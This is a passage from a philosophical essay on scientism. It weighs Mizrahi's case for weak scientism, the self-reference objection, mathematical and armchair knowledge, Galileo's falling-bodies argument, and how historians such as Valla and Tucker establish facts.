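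Peels believes that even good evidence of this kind would leave us asking how we could rationally believe scientism itself. Hietanen and colleagues find this puzzling, because scientism is the claim that science generally produces rational belief and other sources don't, so the evidence would bear directly on it. They seem to be right, but whoever runs the comparison still has to choose a standard, and she can't choose it on the basis of a year of forecasts.

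Mizrahi replies to a similar worry that an argument does not become philosophical merely by drawing on philosophical assumptions. He points out that the philosopher William Lane Craig uses the big bang theory in an argument for the existence of God, and nobody calls that argument scientific. This comparison helps Mizrahi less than he supposes, because Craig's argument presumably fails to be scientific because it needs philosophical premises as well as the scientific one, and the same may be true of an argument for scientism. Someone who accepts only what natural science supports can't use even one philosophical premise, though Quine, who defines science more broadly, could use several.

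A simpler problem for strong scientism is that it would probably fail the test. Researchers could use a kitchen camera to check whether people remember what they had for breakfast, and would surely find that most do. Strong scientism would then be false, even if it is coherent and testable.

A comparison also needs a question that both methods can address. If scientists have no method for a question, nobody can show that scientific methods would answer it best. Hietanen and colleagues admit this, but they say that a critic must first produce a case of real knowledge in such a domain. They also ask why scientists wouldn't adopt whatever reliable method had produced it. That reply works only with a broad definition of science. A physicist who learned of a reliable way to interpret poems, for example, would have no reason to call it physics. Given a broad definition, Hietanen and colleagues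 think even strong scientism follows by logic alone.

### Settling for the best source

Supporters of weak scientism can reject the first premise, because they accept that people know things without science. They can therefore defend their view by common sense. Hietanen and colleagues imagine that science requires peer review. Someone who reasons well at home would then not be doing science, but nothing would be wrong with the reasoning. Hietanen and colleagues conclude that even if nobody could test scientism, people could still justify it by non-scientific means, though not in the best possible way.

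This fallback conflicts with their own definition of weak scientism, on which science is the best form of inquiry for *every* form of knowledge. If common sense could justify scientism and science could not, common sense would be the best way to find out at least one important thing. They need to show that scientists could also investigate whether scientism is justified, and do it better. Mizrahi's less demanding version is compatible with an exception.

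### A stance instead of a claim

Ladyman escapes the objection by denying that scientism is a single claim. He takes the idea from Bas van Fraassen, who noticed that empiricism has the same difficulty. If empiricism is the doctrine that all knowledge comes from experience, we can ask how empiricists know this. It is implausible that they learned it from experience, and if they know it in some other way, the doctrine is false. Van Fraassen concluded that there is no one statement a person must believe to be an empiricist. Ladyman thinks the doctrine that all knowledge comes from science leads to the same dilemma, and that either answer can make scientism look "idiotic and dogmatic".

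Understood as a stance, scientism is more like a policy than a claim, and a policy doesn't have to pass its own test. For example, a carpenter can reasonably follow the rule of measuring everything twice before cutting, even though he can't measure the rule itself.

Even if scientism is a stance rather than a thesis, we can still ask what is good about it. Peels argues, as Mizrahi reports, that any such attitude implies a thesis, at least the thesis that we ought to have it. Van Fraassen thinks nobody can justify a stance on neutral ground, although people may find that their lives go better or worse with it by their own standards. But a believer who puts scripture first can also say that life goes better with that stance. Ladyman answers that the commitments of the scientistic stance, unlike those of other stances, are open to criticism and revision. This is an advantage, but anyone who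 cites it is again making a claim that needs support.

Ladyman also concedes that the positive parts of the stance are harder to defend than the negative ones. He is more confident that we can't learn about the fundamental nature of space and time except through science than that science has told us what it is.

### What the success of science shows

Coyne replies to the self-reference objection on Why Evolution Is True that we can accept the methods of science without first giving them a philosophical foundation, because science works. It has helped people eradicate smallpox and send rovers to Mars. These successes are an excellent reason to trust science, but the objection applies only to the claim that science is the sole source of knowledge. A historian can trust vaccines and still think that old letters have taught her things no biologist could have told her.

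Ladyman puts more weight on the comparison with other sources. Religious traditions disagree about the body, the mind and the soul, and have internal disputes over doctrines such as transubstantiation, whereas astronomers in China and Chile test the same theories by the same kinds of methods. He adds that attempts to limit the scope of science have a poor record. Critics first accused people of scientism for wanting to study human behaviour scientifically, but few critics now deny that psychologists and economists have learned something. Critics now usually place the limit at conscious experience, but researchers have made surprising discoveries there too, such as blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to objects they say they cannot see.

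De Ridder, Peels and van Woudenberg object that the success of science does not come close to implying that science is our only route to knowledge. In a November 2025 restatement of his position, Mizrahi agrees that it doesn't imply this. He says the argument need not be deductive, and that success may still be strong evidence for the weaker claim that science is the best route.

The strength of an inference from past success depends on the sample. A doctor who has seen antibiotics cure hundreds of infections has good evidence that they will cure the next one, but almost no evidence about what they will do for a broken leg. Scientists mostly work on questions for which they have a method or can hope to devise one, so their record comes from the domains best suited to their methods. We can't infer much from it about domains where nobody has tried scientific methods.

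Ladyman's examples help here, because psychology was once such a domain. They give good reason to let scientists try, and his core commitment requires little more, but they give weaker reason to expect that scientists will do better than the people already working on the subject.

Peter Harrison raises a different objection, which Mizrahi also discusses. Earlier scientists often gave supernatural explanations, and God had a role in Newtonian mechanics, so Harrison thinks the history of science can't support the view that only natural things exist. He may be right, but the view he disputes is metaphysical scientism, and somebody could reject it by believing in God and still consider science the best source of knowledge about nearly everything else.

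### Mizrahi's figures

Mizrahi has made the most detailed attempt to support weak scientism with data. In 2017 he proposed testing it by comparing samples of scientific and non-scientific knowledge claims. Scientists routinely generalise from samples, so he would regard a favourable result as scientific evidence for scientism.

He compares whole groups of disciplines rather than scoring individual claims, and he begins with how much they publish. According to one study he cites, scientific output grew by less than 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, by 2 to 3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9% in the years up to 2012. At the latest rate, output doubles about every nine years. He also uses the journal database SCImago Journal & Country Rank to compare fields in the United States from 1996 to 2014. The arts and humanities produced only 1 to 3% of the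 articles, and the natural, medical and social sciences produced the rest.

His second measure is how often later publications cite an article. According to the figures he quotes, 12% of articles in medicine, 27% in the natural sciences, 32% in the social sciences and 82% in the humanities are never cited.

### Explanation, prediction and control

The other half of Mizrahi's case concerns quality. He judges a theory by whether it explains what would otherwise be mysterious, makes new predictions that turn out right, and lets people control events. Relativity does well on all three. It explains gravity and the orbits of planets, it predicted that massive objects would delay light as well as bend it, and engineers have to allow for it when they design GPS satellites.

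He compares this with the philosophical theory that there is an external world, which about 82% of philosophers accepted in a survey. The theory would explain why we have the experiences we do, but so would the hypothesis that we are brains in vats. The external-world theory makes no new predictions, and nobody has built anything with it.

The verdict on this pair is hard to dispute, but the pair is not a fair sample. Mizrahi chose one of the greatest theories in physics and a philosophical thesis that nobody expected to produce technology. Comparing a historian's account of how a treaty came about with a speculative paper in cosmology might give a different result. His own proposal to sample many claims was better than relying on one pair.

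Mizrahi searched JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, for articles containing "explain" or a related word, to test the possible objection that the humanities don't try to explain anything. Such words appeared in 37% of articles in the humanities, 31% in the sciences and mathematics, and 37% in the social sciences. This is a crude measure, since an author may only be promising to explain something in the next section. Still, if only scientists explained things, we would hardly expect humanities scholars to mention explanation more often than scientists do.

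From this he argues that everyone who offers explanations should accept the same standards for them. A good explanation covers a lot of facts, fits what we already know, is simple, and has testable consequences. Geologists came to prefer a meteorite impact to volcanic eruptions as the explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction because it accounted for more of the evidence, including a layer of iridium and grains of shocked quartz. People use the same standards when they work out why a car won't start. This is the best part of his argument, because it doesn't require the humanities to imitate physics. But these standards are for judging particular explanations, so he would have to apply them to many explanations before he could rank the disciplines.

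### Brown's objections

Mizrahi's *In Defense of Weak Scientism* responds to the philosopher Christopher Brown, who had raised several objections to the 2017 paper. One was that the view is too weak to be called "scientism", since a person could hold it and value philosophical knowledge almost as highly as scientific knowledge. Mizrahi replies that he is describing what supporters of scientism should believe, regardless of what they have believed so far. This reply seems sufficient, since the objection is about a label.

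Brown also suggested that philosophical knowledge might simply be harder to get, or that, as Aristotle held, a little knowledge of the noblest things might be worth more than a lot of knowledge of lesser ones. Mizrahi dismisses these suggestions as "what ifs". He argues that scientific knowledge is harder to produce, because projects such as the Large Hadron Collider take so much time, money and labour. But the expense of studying a question doesn't always match its difficulty. People can study free will at almost no cost, yet they haven't resolved it after centuries of work.

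The point from Aristotle is more serious than Mizrahi allows. Mizrahi asks what "noble" means, and reasonably says that the origin of the universe should be noble enough for anyone. But counting publications gives every article equal value. He defends this by comparing it to the way philosophers study knowledge in general, regardless of its subject. Those philosophers, however, aren't trying to find out which discipline's knowledge is best.

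Brown listed nine assumptions behind Mizrahi's argument, including that academic knowledge is measurable and that journal articles are a reliable sign of it. He considered them controversial and philosophical, and concluded that the whole argument looked more like philosophy than science. Mizrahi replied that he had given reasons for the assumptions, and that a claim isn't controversial just because somebody can doubt it. He added that scientists routinely doubt one another's premises, and that by Brown's standard Darwin's *Origin of Species* would contain no scientific arguments. Mizrahi is right about that. For weak scientism, though, whether articles are a good sign of knowledge matters much more than whether the argument counts as science.

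Mizrahi and Brown also disagreed about circularity. In 2017 Mizrahi answered the charge that supporting scientism with scientific evidence is viciously circular by arguing that logicians are in the same position. For example, modus ponens lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" together with P, and any proof that this rule is valid has to use the rule itself or others like it. Brown suggested that we might know the rule is valid without inferring it from anything. Mizrahi responded that this abandons the attempt to prove it, and that philosophers have found apparent counterexamples to the rule.

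Even if Mizrahi is right about logic, scientism is a different case. Critics of scientism use modus ponens too, so nobody in this debate needs a proof of it, but they do dispute whether scientific measures of success should decide which knowledge is best. He could better defend his argument by pointing out that his figures could have favoured the humanities. A circular test is worth something if it can fail, as when we use perception to check perception.

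### Wills and the Shakespeare scholars

Bernard Wills, a humanities professor, said he didn't care which disciplines produce more. He asked what would follow if Shakespeare scholars published more papers than physicists. Mizrahi (2018) replies in *Why Scientific Knowledge Is Still the Best* that this would be no problem, because weak scientism is a contingent fact about the present state of research, not a necessary truth.

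Wills found this odd, and his position is the stronger one. Suppose a government paid a hundred thousand people to write articles about *Hamlet*. Shakespeare studies might overtake physics in output within a few years, but nobody would think its results had become better than those of physics. Mizrahi can reply that he also requires quality, but then his argument depends entirely on quality.

He reminds Wills that he counts citations as well as papers, and gives the *h-index* of several fields for 1999 to 2018. A field's h-index is the largest number n for which n of its articles have at least n citations each. Literature scored 67, meaning that 67 of its articles had at least 67 citations each, while philosophy scored 161, psychology 682 and physics 927. He also compares Wills's own record of ten articles and six citations in total with that of a physicist at the same university, who had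 23 articles and 53 citations.

Wills's most interesting example is a scholar of James Joyce who tests an interpretation of *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* against the text. Mizrahi agrees this scholar has knowledge, as weak scientism allows. But he says she is fitting a hypothesis to facts she already has, which he considers less impressive than predicting new ones. He adds that she might benefit from the computer methods of the digital humanities.

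This underestimates literary scholars. Someone who thinks that an author added a passage late can predict that it will be missing from an early draft, and then check. The complaint is also hard to square with Mizrahi's admiration for relativity, since he lists the movement of Mercury's orbit among that theory's novel predictions even though it was already known by 1915.

### Activity and reliability

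The most damaging objection to the figures is that publications and citations measure how active researchers are, not how often they are right. Scientists cite an article when they rely on it, but also when they criticise it or merely want to show that they know the field. Hietanen and colleagues note that the world's most cited people include Marx, Aristotle, Plato, Freud, Chomsky, Hegel and Cicero, all of whom they place in the human sciences. They do not conclude that these men's work is the most trustworthy, or even that anyone can check it.

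Citation counts also depend on how many people work in a field and how many works they cite. Mizrahi's counts of output are also incomplete by his own standard. He defines a discipline's knowledge as what it publishes in articles and books, but his figures cover only journal articles, and scholars in the humanities publish much of their best work in books.

In Figs in Winter's *Against scientism* (2024), Pigliucci objects that Mizrahi's argument seems plausible only because it conflates several senses of "knowledge". His examples are knowing his wife's habits from living with her, knowing how to ride a bicycle, and knowing about Elizabethan literature. He adds that "best" is a value judgement, and that it makes no sense to call scientific knowledge the best without stating the criteria.

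This is too harsh as a reply to the 2017 paper, since Mizrahi did say what he meant by both words. Value judgements can also be tested once we say what we want. Which thermometer is best depends on what we need it for, but if we need accuracy to a tenth of a degree, we can find out. The objection is more effective against what readers may conclude from the paper. If "knowledge" means the published output of academic disciplines, then Mizrahi has not shown that science is better than everyday knowledge, such as knowing what your wife or husband likes for dinner.

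Poliseli and Russo, in *Philosophy of science in practice and weak scientism together apart*, accept Mizrahi's definitions but see no use in ranking kinds of knowledge. They describe philosophers who study how scientists work by combining conceptual analysis with historical research and the kind of observation anthropologists do. In their view, none of these methods outranks the others, and philosophers should choose the one that suits the problem. Mizrahi could accept this advice and keep his ranking, because he ranks kinds of knowledge only on average. But the ranking would then be little help in choosing a method, since what is best on average may not be best for a particular problem.

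In his 2025 restatement, Mizrahi still offers research output and citations as reasons to accept weak scientism, alongside explanation, prediction and control. He also says that critics who demand non-scientific evidence for scientism assume foundationalism. A supporter could instead be a coherentist or a *reliabilist*, who holds that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody has proved the process reliable. Reliabilism answers the charge that nobody could know scientism to be true. But a reliabilist should want to know how often each discipline's results are correct, and the number of articles a discipline publishes is almost no evidence of that.

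Mizrahi has used a more suitable measure elsewhere. Some philosophers argue that today's scientific theories are probably false because most past theories turned out to be false. To test this, he checked whether practising scientists now regard most theories, past and present, as strictly false, and he reports that they do not. Researchers could compare disciplines in a similar way by checking how many claims published fifty years ago in chemistry, economics and history are still accepted. Some of the judges would have to come from outside the discipline being tested, since astrologers, for example, might accept all of astrology's claims. It would be better to test the claims against evidence that nobody had seen when they were published. For history, this could be the contents of an archive that was closed at the time.

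## Do mathematics and philosophy give knowledge outside science?

Researchers could test chemists and historians by checking their old claims against new evidence. This test suits mathematicians poorly, because they can often settle a question by reasoning alone. Philosophers also claim to learn things by reasoning, though they have a much weaker record. If either group does gain knowledge this way and its subject is not a science, strong scientism is false.

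### A proof about primes

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Somebody could keep finding bigger primes for years without learning whether they ever run out. Euclid proved in about 300 BC that they don't.

There is no largest prime, because every finite list of primes is missing at least one. If you multiply all the primes on a list together and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number greater than 1 has at least one prime divisor, so the result must have one that is missing from the list. For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list.

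Observing examples is a poor substitute for proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who checked only the first 40 cases might wrongly conclude that the formula always gives a prime.

A reader needs eyesight to follow a written proof and experience to learn what its words mean, but none of that experience is evidence for the theorem. If mathematics is not a science, a reader who understands the proof knows something that no scientist discovered. This is a problem for weak scientism too, at least for the version that holds that science is the best source of *every* kind of knowledge, because no physicist could give her a better reason to believe the theorem.

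### Truth by definition

The logical empiricists held that mathematical statements are true because of what their words mean and state no facts about the world. Their verification principle allowed such statements. On this view, Euclid's theorem is true in the same way as "a vixen is a female fox", though its truth takes longer to see. A supporter of scientism can then say that science is our only source of knowledge *about the world*.

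No observation seems able to count against arithmetic. If you add two drops of water to two others, you may get one puddle, but nobody concludes that two and two make one. We say instead that the sum doesn't apply to drops that merge.

The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson (2019) objects in *Armchair Philosophy* that a definition alone does not explain how we know something is true. If "vixen" means "female fox", then "a vixen is a female fox" amounts to "a female fox is a female fox". We still have to explain how we know that, and more generally how we know the laws of logic. Williamson adds that unorthodox logicians have doubted every first principle of mathematics while understanding it perfectly well. One principle behind arithmetic is that every whole number has another after it. This looks like a claim about how many numbers there are, and it is hard to see how deciding what a word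 means could make it true.

Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic and found that some of the principles he needed were not self-evident. He concluded in 1907 that we tend to believe such principles "because we can see that their consequences are true". On his account, mathematicians choose axioms partly as physicists choose laws, by how well a few of them explain many accepted facts. Williamson thinks this still describes research on the foundations of mathematics.

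Even if the logical empiricists were right, people who work through Euclid's proof learn something new. Strong scientism would then be defensible only in its restricted form, as a thesis about knowledge of the world.

### Quine's appeal to physics

Quine denied a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths about the world. He thought that scientists test large groups of beliefs together. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse uses a theory of gravity, past observations and mathematics. If the eclipse comes on time, Quine would count that as some evidence for the mathematics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, mathematics is judged by scientific standards on this approach "because everything is". Hilary Putnam, who also influenced the approach, thought it silly to admit that a belief meets every scientific standard and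 then say that this isn't good enough.

In 1993 the philosopher Elliott Sober made what is probably the best objection. Evidence supports a hypothesis over its rivals, and rival physical theories normally share their mathematics. The movement of Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's, but physicists used the same arithmetic to work out what each theory implied. No rival arithmetic predicted anything different, so the success of Einstein's theory gave them no reason to prefer the usual arithmetic. Physicists also don't blame arithmetic when a prediction fails. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers looked for another planet and perhaps rechecked their calculations, but they did not doubt arithmetic itself.

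Quine could answer that changing arithmetic would disrupt all the rest of our knowledge, so it is sensible to change almost anything else first. This explains why people are reluctant to revise arithmetic, but not how Euclid's readers knew that there are infinitely many primes. Physicists have hardly ever needed that theorem. Quine can say that it follows from basic arithmetic, which they use constantly, but the most abstract theories of infinite sets have no such connection with physics. He regarded those theories as a kind of recreation, although mathematicians prove results in them as rigorously as Euclid did.

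### Counting mathematics as a science

A supporter of broad scientism can avoid these difficulties by classing mathematics and logic as sciences. Hietanen and colleagues mention a version that includes the formal sciences along with the natural, human and social ones. Pigliucci objects on the Blog of the APA that logicians and mathematicians need no observations or experiments to reach their conclusions. He adds that they tend to think of truth as agreement among statements, while scientists think of it as agreement with the facts. This second objection is less persuasive, since many mathematicians believe they are discovering facts about numbers.

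Whether mathematics belongs with the sciences depends on why we group them together. Euclid's proof doesn't qualify if the criterion is testing against observation, but it is an excellent example if the criterion is epistemic evaluability, because a reader can check every step. Turunen and colleagues' account therefore gives a reason to include mathematics, while Coyne's definition by hypotheses and tests does not. Critics also worry that adding the formal disciplines empties the word "science" of meaning. A more immediate problem for supporters of scientism is that if they accept proof as a scientific method, they can no longer dismiss a philosopher just because she never does an experiment.

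### Williamson against Rosenberg

Williamson used this point against naturalism in an essay for the *New York Times* in September 2011. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) says that the term has no very precise meaning. The American philosophers who adopted it in the early twentieth century held that nothing supernatural exists. They also held that people should use the scientific method to investigate every part of reality, a claim close to scientism.

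The Brains Blog's *Williamson on Naturalism* reads Williamson's essay as posing a dilemma for naturalists. They might mean that only things of a certain sort exist, but then they must say which sort, and Williamson thinks they have no adequate answer. Or they might mean that the scientific method is the only legitimate way to find out what exists, but then they must say what that method is, and Williamson asks whether mathematics counts as science. If it does, the scientific method includes reasoning without experiments. If it doesn't, naturalists are ranking the methods of physics above mathematical proof, even though physicists depend on mathematics and mathematicians have an outstanding record of their own.

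Rosenberg replied two weeks later. According to Why Evolution Is True's *A defense of naturalism—and scientism* (2011), one of his two main points was that science wins because it works, a line he took from the physicist Stephen Hawking. Coyne thought the reply "succinct and devastating". It is weak as an answer about mathematics, because mathematics works too, and most of physics would not work without it. The two philosophers continued the argument in four chapters of a Routledge collection edited by Matthew Haug.

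Rosenberg told Richard Marshall, in the interview *The Mad Dog Naturalist*, that the hardest questions for naturalism are about the nature of mathematics and how we know it. He explains why in *Mathematics*, an interview for Why Are We Here?. He thinks of knowledge as a causal process connecting a person with the thing she knows. A woman can see a tree because light travels from it to her eyes, but the number 7 has no location, and nothing travels from it to her. Rosenberg calls our knowledge of mathematics "a deep mystery".

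According to the review of *Science Unlimited* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he has suggested a solution that combines David Lewis's reduction of numbers to classes with fictionalism. Fictionalists treat mathematics somewhat like a story. "There is no largest prime" would be true in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true, even if no numbers exist. The reviewer doubts that saving radical scientism justifies such an elaborate theory. The solution also seems incomplete, since a fictionalist still has to accept that the theorem follows from the axioms, and people know this by reasoning, not by observation.

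Rosenberg has two further replies. The first is that his opponents can't explain mathematical knowledge either. This is fair against anyone who claims to have an explanation, but a critic of scientism needs only the fact that people have the knowledge. The second is that science has explained so much in the last four hundred years that we should expect it to explain mathematical knowledge too. In the same interview, he even defines scientism as the prediction that science will eventually answer such questions. That prediction may be right, but it is different from the claim that only science gives knowledge. A student who has understood Euclid's proof has knowledge that is a counterexample to that claim, even if no one can yet explain how she got it.

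### Is philosophy dead?

Hawking and his fellow physicist Leonard Mlodinow began their 2010 book *The Grand Design* by asking what reality is, where everything came from and whether the universe needed a creator. They say these were traditionally questions for philosophy, "but philosophy is dead", and complain that philosophers have not kept up with science, especially physics (quoted in *The Folly of Scientism*, The New Atlantis).

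Critics often reply that it is a philosophical claim to say physicists can answer every question about reality. No observation could show that they can, and anyone who argues for it is doing philosophy. Hawking and Mlodinow do this themselves when they discuss a creator. They say that the laws of our universe suit living things because there are many universes with different laws, and with enough of them, some were bound to be suitable. The biologist Austin Hughes replies in The New Atlantis that a coin is certain to land heads or tails if he tosses it, but he didn't have to toss it. Similarly, even if many universes make a habitable one certain, we can still ask why there are any universes at all. That question may have no answer, but observing another universe would not tell us whether it does.

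The reply shows that Hawking and Mlodinow were doing philosophy, but not that philosophers know very much. A person can make one argument of a certain kind to show, correctly, that such arguments are usually a waste of time. Hawking and Mlodinow's complaint that philosophers have not kept up with physics is a factual claim, and it is unfair to philosophers such as Norton, who has written at length about relativity.

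Supporters of broad scientism can treat good philosophy as part of science, so they needn't think philosophy is dead. Quine treated it this way, and the biologist Richard Dawkins seems to agree. According to Hietanen and colleagues, Dawkins thinks that people can do science in an armchair and that some philosophers who work on conceptual questions count as scientists. *The Problem with Scientism*, a 2018 post on the Blog of the APA, accuses him of using philosophical arguments against God without realising it. If Dawkins counts such arguments as science, he can accept the description and deny that it is a criticism. The dispute over his way of arguing would then be about what to call it.

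### What philosophers can learn by thinking

The best evidence that philosophers have found things out comes from small results. For a long time, many philosophers assumed that knowledge is true belief backed by a good reason. Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man has a true belief and a good reason for it, since clocks are normally reliable, but most people judge that he doesn't know the time. This imagined case shows that the definition is wrong, or at least incomplete, without anyone having to find a real one.

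Some critics want philosophers to check such judgements with surveys. Early surveys appeared to show that people's verdicts varied with ethnicity and gender, but Williamson says that researchers using better methods have generally not found this. He also doesn't think agreement would prove a verdict right, because everyone might share the same bias. He told Marshall, in *Classical Investigations*, that our ability to do thought experiments is a by-product of our ability to answer ordinary "what if" questions. People who were hopeless at answering those questions would make terrible decisions, so we have some reason to trust the answers.

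On this account, armchair thinking draws on experience. In Williamson's examples, you can tell without getting up that you would see a tree if you were in the middle of a forest, but not whether you would see one from his bedroom window. You can judge the forest case because you have learned about forests, even though you have never visited that particular one. According to a review of *The Cambridge Companion to Philosophical Methodology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith similarly says that people bring their earlier beliefs to the armchair, including those they got from experience.

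Williamson concludes that philosophy is a science like mathematics, though not a natural science. He thinks people underestimate its progress because they expect it to discover universal laws. Many natural scientists build simplified models instead. To understand why no species has three sexes, a biologist can invent rules for three-sex reproduction and calculate what would go wrong. Philosophers have similarly built models of what people know about one another's knowledge, which computer scientists and economists now use. In *Philosophy or Auto-Anthropology?*, Daniel Dennett (2019) agrees that philosophy at its best is this kind of armchair science. The models are good evidence of progress in logic and the study of language, but weaker evidence of progress on free will, where philosophers have many careful theories and no agreement about which is right.

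Rosenberg gives philosophers a smaller role. In the interview with Marshall, he says their greatest achievement is to ask questions that scientists haven't thought of and can't yet answer. When a clever argument conflicts with science, he advises us to trust the science even if we can't find the mistake. He mentions the paradoxes of Zeno, who argued in the fifth century BC that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because by the time the fast runner reaches the place where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on. As Rosenberg says, we can be sure something is wrong with the argument. But we know this because we have seen people overtake each other, and it was mathematicians who explained how infinitely many shorter and shorter stages can take a finite time.

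### Galileo's falling bodies

Physicists also use arguments that need no experiment. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacks Aristotle's view that heavier things fall faster, beginning with such an argument. He supposes that a large stone falls at a speed of eight units and a small one at four, then imagines tying them together and dropping them.

- The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight.
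- The pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should fall at more than eight.

If heavier bodies fell faster, a heavy body tied to a light one would have to fall both faster and slower than the heavy body alone. That is impossible, so Galileo concludes that heavy and light bodies of the same material fall at the same speed, setting aside air resistance.

The philosopher James Robert Brown thinks that Galileo's thought experiment gave him new knowledge of nature without new data, through a kind of intellectual insight into the laws of nature. Norton thinks that a thought experiment is just an argument with picturesque details. If its conclusion is about the world, at least one of its premises is too, and people learned that premise from experience. Galileo's readers, for example, knew from ordinary life that a slow thing tied to a fast one tends to hold it back.

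Norton's view fits the example better, because the argument proves less than Galileo wanted. Suppose two balls of the same size fall through air, and one is four times as heavy as the other. Each soon reaches a steady speed whose square is roughly proportional to its weight divided by the area facing the air. If the light ball falls at a speed of 1, the heavy ball falls at 2. Tied side by side, they have five times the light ball's weight and twice its area, so they fall at the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. The pair weighs more than the heavy ball but falls more slowly, and this is not a contradiction, because speed here depends on area as well as weight.

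Galileo's argument therefore refutes the claim that a heavier body *always* falls faster. To conclude that all bodies fall at the same rate without air, he also had to assume that nothing else about a body affects its fall. Nobody can establish this by thinking alone. A body's fall might have depended on what it was made of, and physicists are still testing whether it does. An experiment on a French satellite compared titanium with a platinum alloy and found no difference in how they fell, to within a few parts in a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

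Still, Galileo's readers did learn something without new data, since anyone who held the Aristotelian view could infer from beliefs they already had that it was false. If physicists can improve their knowledge in this way, a supporter of scientism has no good reason to say that philosophers never do. Unlike philosophers, though, physicists can usually test what such reasoning leaves unsettled, as they did with the satellite.

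### Would scientism threaten philosophers?

Amanda Bryant, in *The Supposed Spectre of Scientism*, asks what else would have to be true for scientism to harm philosophers, for example by taking away their jobs, status or preferred methods. To conclude that philosophers have no knowledge because only science gives it, we must also assume that philosophy isn't science. Anyone who assumes this should be able to name something that scientists do and philosophers don't, and that explains why only scientists gain knowledge. Experiment is the obvious candidate, but scientists also use thought experiments, mathematics and speculation. If experiment is essential, then Einstein's armchair reasoning gave him no knowledge until others confirmed it. Bryant thinks this position is defensible but contentious. Many philosophers also use scientific methods, and she finds it "wildly implausible" that none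 of them has ever used one correctly.

Even if philosophers never gained knowledge, their work might improve people's understanding or give them good reasons for beliefs that fall short of knowledge. To conclude that universities should close their philosophy departments, we would have to assume that nothing is worth pursuing there except what science alone can provide. Bryant wants people who feel threatened to notice how many such assumptions this conclusion requires, though she does not try to refute them all.

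Her analysis is a good answer to philosophers who think scientism would make their work worthless by definition. It is less reassuring about their jobs, because the people who pay for universities may hold the assumptions without examining them, or may not care much about knowledge. The review of *Science Unlimited* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a British education minister who wanted every university course to be about "high-skilled employability". He had nothing against medieval history but wanted the incentives to go to subjects the country needs. A philosopher or a mathematician who studies primes could prove to him that they have knowledge and still lose their funding.

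## Can history, traditional knowledge and ethics count as science?

Hardly anyone denies that historians know things, but philosophers disagree about how historians find things out and whether history is enough like physics or geology to be called a science. People ask the same questions about the traditional knowledge of indigenous peoples and about ethics, and usually debate them more heatedly. Some of these disagreements are about method, and others are only about the word "science".

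### Laws and thoughts

Carl Hempel argued in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) that historians explain events in the same way as physicists. To explain why a car's radiator cracked overnight, we mention that it was full of water, its cap was tight and the temperature fell below freezing, and we rely on laws about how water expands when it freezes. Hempel thought a historian who says that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because of drought and sandstorms also relies on a law, perhaps that people tend to move to places with better living conditions. Historians seldom state such laws, and Hempel admitted that it would be hard to state them precisely. He called most historical explanations "explanation sketches", which further research could fill in.

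If Hempel is right, history belongs with the sciences but is less developed. William Dray, a Canadian philosopher, replied in 1957 that the laws are either false or useless. A historian might say that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. But some rulers who harm their countries die loved, so no law says that such rulers die unpopular. We could add conditions about his wars, his taxes and his persecution of Protestants until no exceptions remained, but by then the "law" might apply only to Louis. Hempel could answer that many laws only describe what usually happens. That answer works fairly well when historians are explaining what thousands of farmers did, but less well when they are explaining why one king died unpopular.

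The philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood thought the search for laws in history was a mistake. In *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946, he distinguished the outside of an action from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was a man crossing a river with soldiers, and the inside was his decision to defy the law of the Republic. Collingwood thought a historian could understand why an emperor issued an edict only by seeing the problem as the emperor saw it and thinking through the reasons for his choice. He called this re-enacting past thought, and claimed that "all history is the history of thought".

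That claim leaves out a lot of what historians study, such as plagues, bad harvests and price rises that nobody intended. A historian's account of someone's reasoning also needs checking, because a historian can think through an excellent set of reasons that Caesar never had. Collingwood knew this, and compared the historian to a detective who puts questions to the evidence. He also called history a science, in the old sense of an organised body of knowledge. So he and Hempel could both use the word while disagreeing about method. Neither had much to say about how historians establish what happened.

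### The Donation of Constantine

Lorenzo Valla provided a famous example in 1440. For centuries popes had appealed to a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave Pope Sylvester authority over Rome and the western provinces early in the fourth century. Valla had a motive for attacking the decree because his employer, the king of Aragon, was in conflict with the pope, but Valla's arguments were good.

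The decree mentions "satraps" among the emperor's officials, a title that Romans of the time used for Persian governors. It lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, but also says that Constantine still intends to build the city. Its Latin contains expressions from a later period. Valla also pointed out that the fourth-century historian Eutropius reported that Constantine left the empire to his sons, and that no record shows Sylvester governing any of it. Valla concluded that somebody had forged the decree long after Constantine's death. Most historians now date it to the eighth century.

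In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker uses Bayesian probability to explain such inferences. Historians compare how likely the surviving evidence would be under rival accounts of where it came from. One of Constantine's clerks would almost certainly not have listed the see of a city that did not exist yet, whereas a forger four hundred years later could easily have done so. A copyist could have added the name to a genuine text, but that would not explain why the Latin throughout is from a later period.

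Tucker is especially interested in cases where several sources agree. Suppose three chronicles give the same account of a battle. A historian first asks whether the writers would be likely to agree so closely without a common source of information. If not, she asks what that source was. They may all have seen the battle, two may have copied the third, or all three may have used a lost text. If they share an odd spelling mistake, copying is the likely explanation, and the three chronicles then provide little more evidence than one. If they agree about the battle but differ in wording and politics, she has better evidence that it happened as they describe. She can then infer what the common source was probably like.

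Tucker thinks historians of different nations, religions and political parties agree about a great deal because they share knowledge they reached in this way. He accepts that the evidence often doesn't settle larger questions, and that historians then divide into schools.

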